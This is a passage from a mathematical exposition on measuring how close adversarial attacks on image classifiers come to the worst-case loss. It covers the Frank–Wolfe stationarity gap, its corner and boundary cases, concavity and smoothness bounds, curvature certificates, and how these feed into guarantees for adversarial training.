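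The gap is computed the same way for other norms. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) tabulates the best linear step for three of them. When the limit applies to the sum of absolute changes, the best step puts the whole change ε on the pixel value with the steepest slope, and the gap is ε·max|gᵢ| − ⟨r, g⟩. After ten steps under this limit, the paper's Frank–Wolfe attack changed an average of fewer than three of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

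### When the gap is zero

No term in the sum over pixels can be negative, so the gap is zero only if every term is. Each pixel must have a zero slope or be at the limit that its slope points to. That leaves three kinds of point:

- The whole gradient vanishes. The input can be anywhere in the cube, and it may be a maximum, a saddle or even a minimum.
- Every pixel is at the limit that matches the sign of its slope, so the input is a corner.
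- Some pixels are at matching limits and the rest have zero slope, so the input can lie partway along a face of the cube.

Wang and colleagues list only two cases in which the gap is zero, a vanishing gradient and a perturbation at the corner that matches the gradient's signs. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) repeats their account. The gap is also zero when some components of the gradient vanish and the perturbation is at the matching bound in the others. For example, the loss 3r₁ − (r₂ − 0.05)² with ε = 0.1 has its maximum at r = (0.1, 0.05), where the gradient is (3, 0). The gap is zero there, although the gradient is nonzero and the point is not a corner.

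Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, study an idealised attack that moves continuously along the gradient and ignores a pixel's slope once that pixel reaches a limit. This flow can stop on a face, as in the mixed case. But it ignores the slope whichever way it points, so on the two-pixel toy loss, a flow that started at the FGSM corner (8, −8) would stay there even though both slopes point back into the square. The gap at that corner is 0.64, twice its value at the clean input.

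Attacks on adversarially trained networks seem to end near corners. In *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) ran 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks on CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures and measured ‖r‖₂/(ε√n), where r is the perturbation and n is the number of pixel values. This ratio, which reaches 1 only at a corner, was close to 1 for adversarially trained networks and clearly lower for ordinary ones. They did not report gaps, so it is still a guess that when the gap is zero on a robust network, the perturbation is usually at the corner whose signs match the gradient's.

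### Why a matching corner is a local maximum

A zero gap is a statement about slopes, but at a matching corner it implies more. Suppose that rᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ) for every pixel, that no gᵢ is zero and that the loss is differentiable at x. Let b > 0 be the smallest |gᵢ|, and let x + d be any other allowed input. No pixel can move further uphill, so each dᵢ is zero or has the opposite sign to gᵢ. Hence gᵢdᵢ = −|gᵢ||dᵢ|, and

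⟨d, g⟩ = −Σ |gᵢ||dᵢ| ≤ −b‖d‖₁.

Differentiability means that the error of the linear approximation becomes negligible compared with ‖d‖₁ as d shrinks. Close enough to x, the error is below ½b‖d‖₁, and therefore

ℓ(x + d) ≤ ℓ(x) − ½b‖d‖₁ < ℓ(x).

So x is a strict local maximum, meaning that every other allowed input near it has a lower loss. The proof uses no second derivatives. If the loss is also L-smooth, it is lower at every other allowed input in which every pixel differs from x by less than 2b/L, because ‖d‖₂² is at most ‖d‖₁ times the largest |dᵢ|. The toy loss has L = 0.005. At its poor local maximum (−8, −8), the gap is zero and the smallest slope b is 0.01, so the guaranteed radius 2b/L is 4 pixel levels.

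The condition on zero slopes is needed. At the corner (ε, ε), the loss r₁ + (r₂ − ε)² has gradient (1, 0) and the gap is zero, yet moving the second pixel back into the square raises the loss. Braun and colleagues note that, in general, a zero gap is necessary but not sufficient for a local optimum without convexity.

Differentiability matters too, since ReLU networks have kinks. Consider one pixel with the loss 1 − |r|, which peaks at r = 0. At any other r, the slope has size 1 and points back to the peak. The linear approximation extends that slope to the opposite end of the allowed range [−ε, ε], so the gap is ε + |r|. An attack that stopped at r = 0.001 would be within 0.001 of the maximum loss but still have a gap larger than ε. *Frank-Wolfe with Moreau Envelope Smoothing for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) calls the Frank–Wolfe gap a natural certificate of stationarity for smooth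 objectives, but warns that the gap on a smoothed copy of a kinked objective does not automatically measure stationarity for the original.

### Units and normalisation

The gap is a slope times a distance, so it has the units of the loss. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes each slope 255 times smaller and each distance 255 times larger, so the gap stays the same. Wang and colleagues call this property affine invariance and add that the gap is not tied to any norm. This is true once the perturbation set is fixed, but the choice of norm still matters because it determines the shape of the set, such as a cube or a ball.

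Rescaling the loss, by contrast, changes the gap. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the gap by ten without moving any adversarial input. Cross-entropy also shrinks the gap when the model is confident in the correct class. For two classes with score margin m, g = (1 − p_y)∇m, so the gap of the loss is the gap of m multiplied by 1 − p_y. Suppose the model puts 99% on the correct class and the remaining moves could raise m by 2. The gap is then only 0.02, although the loss would rise by about 0.06 because its slope grows along the way. When the gradient rounds to zero, as in Atzmon's model, the gap is zero too.

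A gap of 0.05 on one model is therefore not comparable with 0.05 on another. Dividing by ε‖g‖₁ removes the scale:

c(x)/(ε‖g‖₁) = 1 − ⟨r, g⟩/(ε‖g‖₁).

Since ⟨r, g⟩ lies between −ε‖g‖₁ and ε‖g‖₁, the ratio ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 at a matching corner, 1 at the clean input and 2 at the corner where every pixel is at the wrong limit. The toy loss covers the whole range.

| Input | r | Loss | ‖g‖₂ | Gap | Normalised gap |
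|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| FGSM | (8, −8) | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.64 | 2.00 |
| PGD, one step | (5, −5) | 1.075 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 1.31 |
| PGD, two steps | (8, 0) | 1.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Worst allowed | (8, 8) | 1.48 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |

The normalised gap can be misleading at or near maxima inside the cube. With the loss −r² and ε = 0.1, an attack that stops at r = 0.01 is almost at the maximum. The slope there is −0.02 and the raw gap is 0.02 × 0.11 = 0.0022, but the normalised gap is 1.1, worse than the value of 1 typical of a clean input. At the maximum itself, the normalised gap is 0/0. It makes sense to report both the raw gap, to indicate how much the loss could still rise, and the normalised gap, to compare models.

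### Correcting for the range of valid pixels

The closed form assumes that every pixel can move by ε in both directions, but a white pixel can't become lighter and a black one can't become darker. Wang and colleagues define the perturbation set without this restriction. Chen and colleagues mention it in a footnote and clip the image to valid values after each step.

For pixels between 0 and 1, the true limits for pixel i are

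lᵢ = max(0, xᵢ⁰ − ε) and uᵢ = min(1, xᵢ⁰ + ε).

The pixels still move independently, so the same argument applies. A pixel with a positive slope should go to uᵢ and one with a negative slope to lᵢ, which gives

c(x) = Σ gᵢ(uᵢ − xᵢ) over pixels with gᵢ > 0, plus Σ |gᵢ|(xᵢ − lᵢ) over pixels with gᵢ < 0.

In the example with g = (3, −1), suppose the second pixel has a clean value of 0.02 and a current value of 0.07. Pixel values cannot go below 0, so it can fall by at most 0.07, whereas the plain formula gives 0.15, which would take it to −0.08. Accounting for this limit reduces the gap from 0.15 to 0.07.

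The plain formula can only overstate the gap, because it maximises over a larger set. The error can be large on MNIST, where most of the image is black background and ε is often 0.3. Each black pixel with a negative slope adds 0.3|gᵢ| to the plain gap although its value cannot go below 0, so the plain gap would be positive even for a perfect attack. The corner proof still holds with lᵢ and uᵢ as the limits, and dividing the gap computed with these limits by ½Σ|gᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ) restores the range from 0 to 2.

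With a Euclidean limit, the correction no longer has a simple formula. The best x′ is x⁰ + t·g, clipped to valid values. A one-dimensional search finds the t at which x′ reaches the limit. Alternatively, a general solver such as PWCF, from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), can take the pixel range as an explicit constraint.

These formulas all assume that x is an allowed input. With ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and r = (0.12, −0.05), the first pixel is 0.02 past its limit and contributes −0.06, the second contributes 0.05, and the gap is −0.01. A negative gap always means that the input is outside the allowed set, but an input outside the set can still have a positive gap if other pixels outweigh the negative terms. A solver that passes through points outside the set therefore needs a separate check. PyGRANSO, the solver in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond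 ℓp Metrics* (2022), has stopping rules for both stationarity and total constraint violation.

### How the gap differs from related measures

The loss measures how much the attack has achieved so far, and the gap is a linear estimate of how much one more move could add. Wang and colleagues followed 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images through PGD. The gap fell towards zero for all of them, while the losses levelled off at widely different values. The gap is useful in practice because zero is a common target for every image, whereas the loss has no such target. Wang and colleagues also sorted PGD examples with gaps from 0 to 0.1 into 20 groups by gap, and the groups with lower gaps had higher average losses and lower accuracy.

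An average relation like this can fail for a single image. *DAC-LoRA* (2025), a method for adapting pretrained models with few examples, treats a lower FOSC score as a sign of a stronger adversarial example. But between the first and second PGD steps in the table, the gap rises from 0.21 to 0.24 even though the loss also rises, from 1.075 to 1.24.

Attack success depends only on whether the label changes, so an attack can succeed long before the loss peaks. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. Their attack reached its chosen wrong label on all 250 test images, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.019. When no pixel has reached a limit, the gap is positive unless the whole gradient is zero, so a successful attack can still leave a positive gap. An attack on a robust image can also end with a gap of zero and the label unchanged.

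The projected-gradient norm is more similar to the gap. It is the distance an input moves when one adds the gradient to it and projects the result back into the set. In the cube, pixel i moves by |gᵢ| or by its remaining room, whichever is smaller. The square of the smaller number is at most the product of the two, so summing over pixels shows that the squared norm never exceeds the gap. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021) proves this for any closed convex set. Both measures are zero at the same points, but the projected-gradient norm depends on the units of both the gradient and the input because it adds one to the other. In the example with g = (3, −1) and r = (0.1, 0.05), the norm is 0.15, equal to the gap. Doubling the loss doubles the gap but leaves the norm at 0.15, because the second pixel already moves as far as it can.

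Many optimisation papers use a variant, the gradient mapping, which takes a step of g/β before projecting and multiplies the resulting move by β. The Frank–Wolfe gap involves no step size. *Constrained Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with State-dependent Markov Data* (Roy, Balasubramanian and Ghadimi, 2022) states that the squared norm of the gradient mapping is at most the Frank–Wolfe gap. The correct bound is β times the gap, and the printed version can fail when β is above 1.

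The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions are the standard way to describe a stationary point under constraints. They assign each limit a non-negative multiplier, and together the multipliers must account for the whole gradient. A multiplier may be positive only if the input is at the corresponding limit. The usual residual is the length of the part of the gradient that such multipliers cannot account for. In the cube, that part consists of the slopes of all pixels that can still move in the direction that increases the loss. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* proves that the gap is at most D times this residual, so a small residual guarantees a small gap.

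A small gap does not imply a small residual. Suppose ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and r = (0.0999, −0.1). The first pixel has 0.0001 of room left, so the gap is 0.0003, but the residual is 3. When the pixel reaches its limit, the residual jumps to zero. *Avoiding bad steps in Frank Wolfe variants* (2020) proves a 1/√k rate after k steps for the residual, the stricter measure, using modified Frank–Wolfe methods. The gap is more useful for an attack that stops just short of a corner.

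The gap is also a KKT residual, but of another kind. If each pixel's uphill limit is given the multiplier |gᵢ|, the multipliers account for the gradient exactly, but some of them belong to limits that the input has not reached. The gap c(x) is the sum of each multiplier times the remaining distance to its limit, Σ|gᵢ|(ε − rᵢ·sign(gᵢ)).

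## When a stationary input is close to the worst case

Suppose a single pixel may change by any r from −1 to 1, and the loss is f(r) = r² + 0.2r. The slope is 2r + 0.2, and the stationarity gap is zero at r = −1, r = −0.1 and r = 1, where the loss is 0.8, −0.01 and 1.2 respectively.

| r | Loss | Slope | Gap | Shortfall from the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| −0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
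| 0 (clean) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |

The loss has its global maximum at r = 1, a lower local maximum at r = −1 and its global minimum at r = −0.1. An attack rarely stops at the minimum, because any small push away from it grows. But PGD from a random start ends at the lower maximum whenever it starts below −0.1, which happens 45% of the time.

Wang and colleagues call an input a δ-approximate maximiser if its gap is at most δ. By that definition the global minimum in the table is a perfect maximiser. Getting from a small gap to a nearly maximal loss takes an argument with two premises:

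- No allowed move from x raises the linear approximation of the loss by more than δ.
- At the worst allowed input, the true loss is no higher than the linear approximation made at x.

Together, the premise about allowed moves and the premise about the approximation imply that the loss at x is within δ of the maximum. Computing the gap checks only the first premise. The second depends on the shape of the loss between x and an input the attack may never have visited. It fails badly at r = −0.1, because the linear approximation taken there has the constant value −0.01, while the loss at r = 1 is 1.2.

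### What concavity gives

If the loss is concave, the linear approximation is never too low. To see why, let x* be the worst allowed input and move a fraction t of the way from x towards it. Concavity puts the loss there on or above the straight line between the two end values:

ℓ(x + t(x* − x)) ≥ ℓ(x) + t(ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x)).

Subtract ℓ(x), divide by t and let t shrink to zero. The left side becomes the slope at x in the direction of x*, so

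ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x) ≤ ⟨x* − x, g⟩ ≤ c(x).

The last step follows from the definition of c(x). So when the loss is concave, an attack that stops with a gap of 0.05 has reached a loss within 0.05 of the maximum, regardless of where it started.

Concavity alone does not place x near x*, because the loss may have a wide, flat top. Strong concavity rules this out by requiring a minimum amount μ of downward curvature in every direction. For any two allowed inputs,

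ℓ(x₁) ≤ ℓ(x₂) + ⟨x₁ − x₂, ∇ℓ(x₂)⟩ − (μ/2)‖x₁ − x₂‖₂².

Write this once with x₁ = x* and x₂ = x, once with the roles exchanged, and add the two lines. The losses cancel, which leaves

μ‖x* − x‖₂² ≤ ⟨x* − x, g⟩ + ⟨x − x*, ∇ℓ(x*)⟩.

The first product is at most δ if the gap at x is at most δ. The other is at most zero, because no allowed direction raises the loss from its maximum. Therefore

‖x* − x‖₂ ≤ √(δ/μ).

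This is the proof that Wang and colleagues give, except that two of their lines misprint the gradient as being with respect to θ instead of x. The usefulness of the bound depends on μ. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, no two allowed inputs are more than about 3.5 apart. With δ = 0.1 and μ = 1, the bound guarantees that the attack has come within 0.32 of the worst input. With μ = 0.008, the bound is 3.5, which every allowed input satisfies.

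### Why ReLU networks fail the test

Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly concave within the cube around every training image. This assumption is false for their networks, which use ReLU units and the cross-entropy loss.

As long as no unit switches state, the loss is convex in the image, and one can write down its curvature exactly. Move the input in some direction at unit speed, and let aᵢ be the rate at which the score of class i changes. The second derivative of the loss in that direction is

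Σ pᵢaᵢ² − (Σ pᵢaᵢ)²,

with both sums over all classes. This is the variance of the rates when class i has probability pᵢ, and a variance is never negative. Strong concavity needs the second derivative to be −μ or less in every direction. A ReLU network divides the cube into finitely many regions where the scores are linear, at least one of them has room to move in every direction, and one such region is enough to break the condition for any μ above zero.

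Downward bends at the kinks between regions could in principle make a piecewise linear loss concave, but not strongly concave, because strong concavity also requires downward curvature inside each region.

For support, Wang and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues and by Lee and Raginsky that connects robust optimisation with its distributional version. However, Sinha and colleagues proved strong concavity for the loss minus a penalty, not for the loss itself. Wang and colleagues also remark that the inner problem becomes more concave and easier to solve as ε shrinks. It does become easier, since the loss is closer to linear in a small cube. But with a ReLU network it does not become more concave, because once the cube fits inside one linear region, the loss is convex throughout the cube.

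The dips in the loss that Mądry and colleagues found between pairs of maxima are also direct evidence that the loss is not concave, since a concave function cannot dip between two points.

### An exact attack on a convex loss

The attack can still succeed. For example, FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, even though the loss is convex. Let y be +1 or −1, let s = y(⟨w, x⟩ + b) be the margin in favour of the correct class, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−s)). The loss falls as s rises, so the worst input is the one with the smallest margin. *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) uses this exact solution, which holds for any decreasing loss, to prove guarantees for adversarial training that are out of reach for neural networks.

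For this classifier, the gap works out as

c(x) = (1 − p_y)(s − s_min),

where s_min is the smallest margin in the cube. It is zero only when s = s_min, so every stationary input is a global maximum. The reason is that the loss depends on a single linear quantity and always moves the same way with it. Concavity has nothing to do with it.

A small positive gap can still understate how much the loss could rise, as it did for the model that put 99% probability on the correct class. When the loss is convex, the inequality from the concavity proof is reversed. The linear approximation never exceeds the loss, so the shortfall is at least c(x), but in general no multiple of c(x) bounds it from above.

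With a third class, a stationary input may not be the worst case, even if the model is linear. Suppose one pixel r ranges from −1 to 1, the correct class has score 0 and the two wrong classes have scores 3r and −2r. The loss is log(1 + e^(3r) + e^(−2r)), which is 3.05 at r = 1 and 2.13 at r = −1. Both ends are local maxima with a gap of zero, because each maximises the score of one wrong class. An attack that targets one wrong class at a time avoids the problem, since each margin is linear. The targeted attack in AutoAttack does this, but the margins of a deep network are not linear.

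### What smoothness gives

A weaker assumption than concavity limits how far the loss can curve upwards. If the loss is L-smooth, the linear approximation at x is too low by at most (L/2)‖x′ − x‖₂² at any other input x′. Opposite corners of the cube are 2ε√d apart, where d is the number of pixel values, so

ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x) ≤ c(x) + (L/2)·4ε²d.

The bound doesn't require concavity, but its curvature term doesn't shrink as the attack improves. On CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, and at ε = 8/255 the curvature term is about 6L. With L = 1, the bound would still allow the worst loss to exceed the one found by about 6, even if the gap were zero. That is more than twice the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten classes, which is log 10, or about 2.3. For the curvature term to be 0.1, L would have to be below 0.017. At ε = 1/255 the term is 64 times smaller, about 0.09L.

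An L this small is hard to reconcile with a classifier that an attack can fool. In the linear two-class model, moving across the cube can change the margin by a total of Δ = 2ε‖w‖₁, and if the margin passes through zero on the way, L is ‖w‖₂²/4. Since ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂, the curvature term is at least Δ²/8. If an attack can push the margin from 2 to −2, then Δ = 4 and the term is at least 2, about as large as the rise in the loss from 0.13 to 2.13.

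A better bound is available when the attack has reached a matching corner, where every pixel is at the limit that its slope favours. Moving pixel i back by tᵢ then lowers the linear approximation by |gᵢ|tᵢ, while curvature adds at most (L/2)tᵢ². The sum of the two is largest either at tᵢ = 0 or at the full width tᵢ = 2ε, so

ℓ(x*) − ℓ(x) ≤ 2ε·Σ max(0, Lε − |gᵢ|).

Only pixels with slopes smaller than Lε contribute. If every slope is at least Lε, the corner is a global maximum, even without assuming concavity.

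The two-pixel loss from the opening example has L = 0.005 and ε = 8, so the threshold Lε is 0.04. At its poor local maximum (−8, −8), the slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.05. The refined bound there is 0.48, the plain bound is 1.28 and the true shortfall is 0.32. At the true maximum (8, 8), the shortfall is zero, but the slopes have sizes 0.07 and 0.03, and the refined bound is still 0.16 because one slope is below the threshold. The loss at a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 slopes, and many of them are likely to be below the threshold.

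### Subtracting a penalty

Since the trouble is upward curvature, one remedy is to subtract enough downward curvature to cancel it. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, dropped the hard limit on the perturbation and charged the adversary for distance instead. In the simplest form, the inner problem becomes

φ(x⁰) = max over x of [ℓ(x) − (γ/2)‖x − x⁰‖₂²].

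The penalty has curvature γ in every direction. If the loss is L-smooth and γ is larger than L, the bracket is strongly concave with μ = γ − L. It then has one maximum, gradient ascent approaches that maximum at a steady rate, and a nearly stationary input is near the maximum. Because there is no longer a boundary, even the length of the bracket's gradient G is a sound test, and the value found is within ‖G‖₂²/(2μ) of φ.

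The penalised problem also gives a guarantee about the original one. Any x with ½‖x − x⁰‖₂² ≤ ρ satisfies

ℓ(x) ≤ φ(x⁰) + γρ,

because the bracket is at most φ and the charge for distance is at most γρ. On the one-pixel loss f(r) = r² + 0.2r, L is 2. With γ = 3, the bracket is −0.5r² + 0.2r, which peaks at r = 0.2 with φ = 0.02. For perturbations up to 0.2, the guarantee is 0.02 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.08, exactly the loss at r = 0.2. For perturbations up to 1, it is 1.52, whereas the true maximum is 1.20. With γ = 2.2, the peak moves to r = 1, φ is 0.1 and the guarantee for the whole interval is 1.20, which is exact. The misleading stationary points at −1 and −0.1 have disappeared in both cases.

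Sinha and colleagues state their guarantee for distributions of data. The adversary may replace the true distribution of images with any other that is within a Wasserstein distance ρ of it, meaning that ρ is enough to pay the average cost of moving one onto the other. Such an adversary can leave most images alone and spend the whole budget on a few. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the choice of training data, the expected loss under every such distribution is at most

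γρ + (average of φ over the training data) + a statistical error.

The certificate holds for every ρ at once and, apart from the statistical error, is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations to the training data. The statistical error shrinks with the number of training images but grows with the complexity of the model. Sinha and colleagues admit that this error may be too large for security-critical applications, and they omit it from their plotted curves. The same inequality has no such term when it is applied to a fixed set of test images.

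The restriction to small perturbations is severe. Sinha and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with exponential linear units, which bend gradually where a ReLU has a kink. At the penalty they chose, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the penalty to allow larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for over 10% of the images. They call their method a heuristic like any other for these larger perturbations, and it did worse than ordinary PGD training against large attacks. Their check is also only approximate, because it computes second derivatives at the training images, but the condition has to hold at every input the adversary might reach.

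The method does not transfer to the usual setting of ReLU networks and a limit on how much each pixel can change. No finite γ cancels the curvature of a kink that bends upwards, and a penalty on the largest pixel change adds no curvature in most directions. One could enclose the CIFAR-10 cube in a Euclidean ball of radius about 1.74, but the certificate would then be at least the clean loss plus 1.5L, because φ is at least the clean loss and γ must exceed L.

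### Bounding the curvature of the network

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, kept the hard limit and used the penalty to prove that an attack had succeeded in finding the worst case. They considered a Euclidean ball of radius R and the margin m of one chosen wrong class over the correct one. Suppose that m never curves upwards by more than K. For any γ of at least K, the function

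m(x) + (γ/2)(R² − ‖x − x⁰‖₂²)

is concave, and gradient ascent can find its maximum. Inside the ball the added term is zero or positive, so the maximum is an upper bound on the margin at every allowed input. If the maximiser happens to be exactly at distance R, the added term vanishes there and the bound equals the margin at that point. The attack has then found the worst allowed input and proved it.

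For the one-pixel loss with γ = 2.2, the maximiser is at r = 1, on the boundary, which proves that r = 1 is the worst input. With γ = 3, the maximiser is at r = 0.2, which proves nothing about the interval from −1 to 1. A loose curvature bound therefore makes the method fail, because it requires a large γ, which keeps the attack from reaching the boundary of the ball.

To obtain K, Singla and Feizi computed the network's second derivatives. With two layers, these depend on the input only through the second derivative of each unit's activation function. For a sigmoid unit this always lies between about −0.096 and 0.096, so one can use the worst value for each unit separately. For deeper networks they multiplied bounds on the individual layers, and the result grows quickly with depth. They could also add the bound to the training loss, which trains the network to have little curvature.

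They tested the method on MNIST with R = 0.5 and 1,024 units per layer.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack proved optimal | Closest adversarial input proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, ordinary training | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 layers, curvature penalised | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 layers, ordinary training | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 layers, curvature penalised | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
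| 4 layers, ordinary training | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 layers, curvature penalised | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

The last column concerns a related problem, finding the nearest point at which the chosen wrong class ties with the correct one. For the attack itself, penalising curvature raised the share of images with a proof from almost none to all. It lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point for the two-layer network and three points for the four-layer network.

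The setting is narrow, however. A radius of 0.5 is small compared with the average length of an MNIST image (9.21, according to Sinha and colleagues) and with the distance of 8.4 from the centre to a corner of the usual cube at ε = 0.3. Singla and Feizi aimed each attack only at the wrong class with the highest score, so another class could still be more dangerous. The proofs also require smooth activation functions. Networks trained on PGD examples without the penalty still had high curvature. The certificate therefore requires a specially built network and cannot confirm that PGD did well on an existing one.

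*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) replaces Singla and Feizi's iterative calculation of the certified radius with closed-form solutions. It also uses the curvature bound to prove that an attack must succeed. If K also limits the downward curvature, a step of length t along the gradient of the margin raises the margin by at least t‖∇m‖₂ − (K/2)t². If this increase exceeds the margin's distance below zero, the network misclassifies the perturbed image. At a given radius, some images can be proved neither robust nor vulnerable, and their share measures how inconclusive the curvature bounds are.

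### Whether the local maxima are alike

None of these proofs applies to ordinary ReLU networks. The case for trusting a stationary input there is empirical, and it rests on the idea that different local maxima have about the same loss, so it wouldn't matter which one the attack had reached.

The main evidence is the restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues, in which 100,000 random starts per image led to tightly clustered final losses. The experiment used five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. In a smaller run with 20 starts per image, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. Even halfway between two maxima, the loss was well above the loss at a random point in the cube.

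Ten images is a small sample, but the size of the cube is a bigger problem. If even one start in 10,000 led to a better maximum, 100,000 starts would almost certainly find it. But in 3,072 dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still occupy almost none of the volume. For example, a box that covers 99% of each pixel's range contains only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube's volume. All 100,000 starts could miss a maximum with a basin of that size.

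The starting point also mattered more on the full MNIST test set than the clustered losses suggest. At ε = 0.3, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 93.2% after one 40-step attack run and 90.4% after 20 such runs from different starts, a difference of about 280 of the 10,000 test images. With 100 steps per run, accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 89.3%, so unfinished runs are not the main explanation. Accuracy can fall even when the losses are clustered, because a small difference in loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near the decision boundary. Some defences produce much more rugged losses than these networks have, including logit pairing, which trains a model to give similar scores to pairs of images.

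In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020), Deng, He and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason why PGD does so well. They proved that on a two-layer network with random weights, PGD from a random start almost always gets close to a local maximum of the loss. They assume softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU), a squared-error loss and a Euclidean ball as the perturbation set. Their theorem says "local minimum" because they state it for the negative of the loss.

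The proof covers the interior of the ball first, then the surface. In the interior the gradient never vanishes, so every step raises the loss by an amount proportional to the step size η until the attack reaches the surface. There, the attack can stop only where the gradient is parallel to the radius, since otherwise moving along the surface would still raise the loss. Deng and colleagues showed that the loss at such points curves the same way in all directions along the surface, which excludes saddle points. They also showed that a random start does not lead to the points where the loss on the surface is lowest. The attack comes within O(√η) of a local maximum in O(1/η²) steps.

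A stationary input that PGD reaches may be only a local maximum, but a further result shows that it is the global maximum, and so the worst case, when ε is sufficiently small. As the ball shrinks, the gradient points in nearly the same direction everywhere inside it. Every maximum on the surface lies in the direction of its own gradient from the centre, so the maxima get closer together, and below some threshold of ε there is only one.

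The theorem's conditions are far from practice. The number of hidden units must grow at least as fast as d^(5/2), which is about 17 million for MNIST and 520 million for CIFAR-10, up to an unspecified constant. The radius ε must be below another unspecified constant divided by the square of the logarithm of the number of hidden units, and that square is about 400 for CIFAR-10. Most importantly, the weights must be random, as they are before training. The proof also requires the model's error to stay away from zero throughout the ball, but training is meant to remove that error.

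Deng and colleagues tested what happens later in training. They trained a convolutional network adversarially on MNIST and started PGD from low points of the loss, which are the worst places to start. After a few epochs, the attack still escaped these points easily when the pixel values were on a small scale. After many epochs, escape was significantly harder. The theorem is therefore most reassuring at the start of training, but people attack models after training ends.

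Neither the restarts nor the theorem gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss of a trained network. The restarts only show how the points PGD reaches compare with each other, and the theorem applies to untrained networks. Checking whether PGD misses points with higher loss requires a different search method, such as the exact solvers that have been used on small networks.

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, exploited the same linear regions that rule out strong concavity. The margins are linear within each region, so finding the smallest successful perturbation there is tractable, and their attack searches one region after another. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the attack to large networks. They measured robust accuracy that was similar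 to that under PGD in some cases and significantly lower in others.

*Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) reports a similar test of AutoAttack on three MNIST networks, with 40 correctly classified images each. AutoAttack first looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. A verifier then searched for a smaller one, lowering the limit on perturbation size by 2% at a time until it proved that no adversarial input remained within the limit or 30 minutes had passed. The verifier found a smaller perturbation in 64 of the 120 cases, with an average reduction of 26.3% and a maximum of 58%. If AutoAttack's best perturbation for an image has size 0.100 and the verifier finds one of 0.074, then at ε = 0.08 AutoAttack finds no adversarial input even though one exists.

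## From approximate maximisation to a guarantee about training

Training uses the attack's output only to compute the next update to θ. Wang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, if every attack ends with a stationarity gap of at most δ, training approaches a stationary point of the robust loss, up to an error proportional to δ.

R(θ) is the robust loss on the training set, and q(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at input x. The gradient with respect to the input is still g. Each update moves θ by −η times the average of q(x̂) over a batch, where η is the step size and x̂ is the input the attack found. The ideal update would use the worst allowed input x* instead. R is stationary where its gradient ∇R is zero, meaning that no small change in θ lowers R to first order.

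### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** Moving the input by a distance of 1 changes q by at most L. Moving θ by a distance of 1 changes g by at most L and q by at most K.
- **Strong concavity.** In the cube around each training image, the loss curves downwards by at least μ in every direction.
- **Bounded noise.** The gradient of R computed on a random batch, using the exact worst inputs, has variance at most σ² around the full gradient.

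In this section, L is the sensitivity of the parameter gradient to the input, not the curvature of the loss in the input. L covers two sensitivities for which Wang and colleagues use separate constants, and it equals the larger of those constants.

Let S = K + L²/μ, and let Δ be the amount by which R at the start of training exceeds its minimum. Suppose training makes T updates, with T at least ΔS/σ², and uses the constant step size η = √(Δ/(TSσ²)). Then

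average of E‖∇R(θᵗ)‖² over the T updates ≤ 4σ√(SΔ/T) + 2L²δ/μ,

where E is the expectation over the random batches. The first term halves whenever T quadruples. The second is an error floor that no amount of further training removes. With L = μ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.2, which still allows a gradient of length 0.45.

The proof starts from the bound in the previous section. Under strong concavity, a gap of at most δ places x̂ within √(δ/μ) of x*. By smoothness, the parameter gradient is then wrong by at most

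‖q(x̂) − q(x*)‖₂ ≤ L√(δ/μ),

and averaging over a batch cannot make the error larger.

The next step shows that R itself is smooth, even though the worst input moves as θ changes. Let x₁ and x₂ be the worst inputs for the parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let g₁ and g₂ be the input gradients at x₁ under the two sets of parameters. Strong concavity gives

μ‖x₁ − x₂‖₂² ≤ ⟨x₂ − x₁, g₂⟩.

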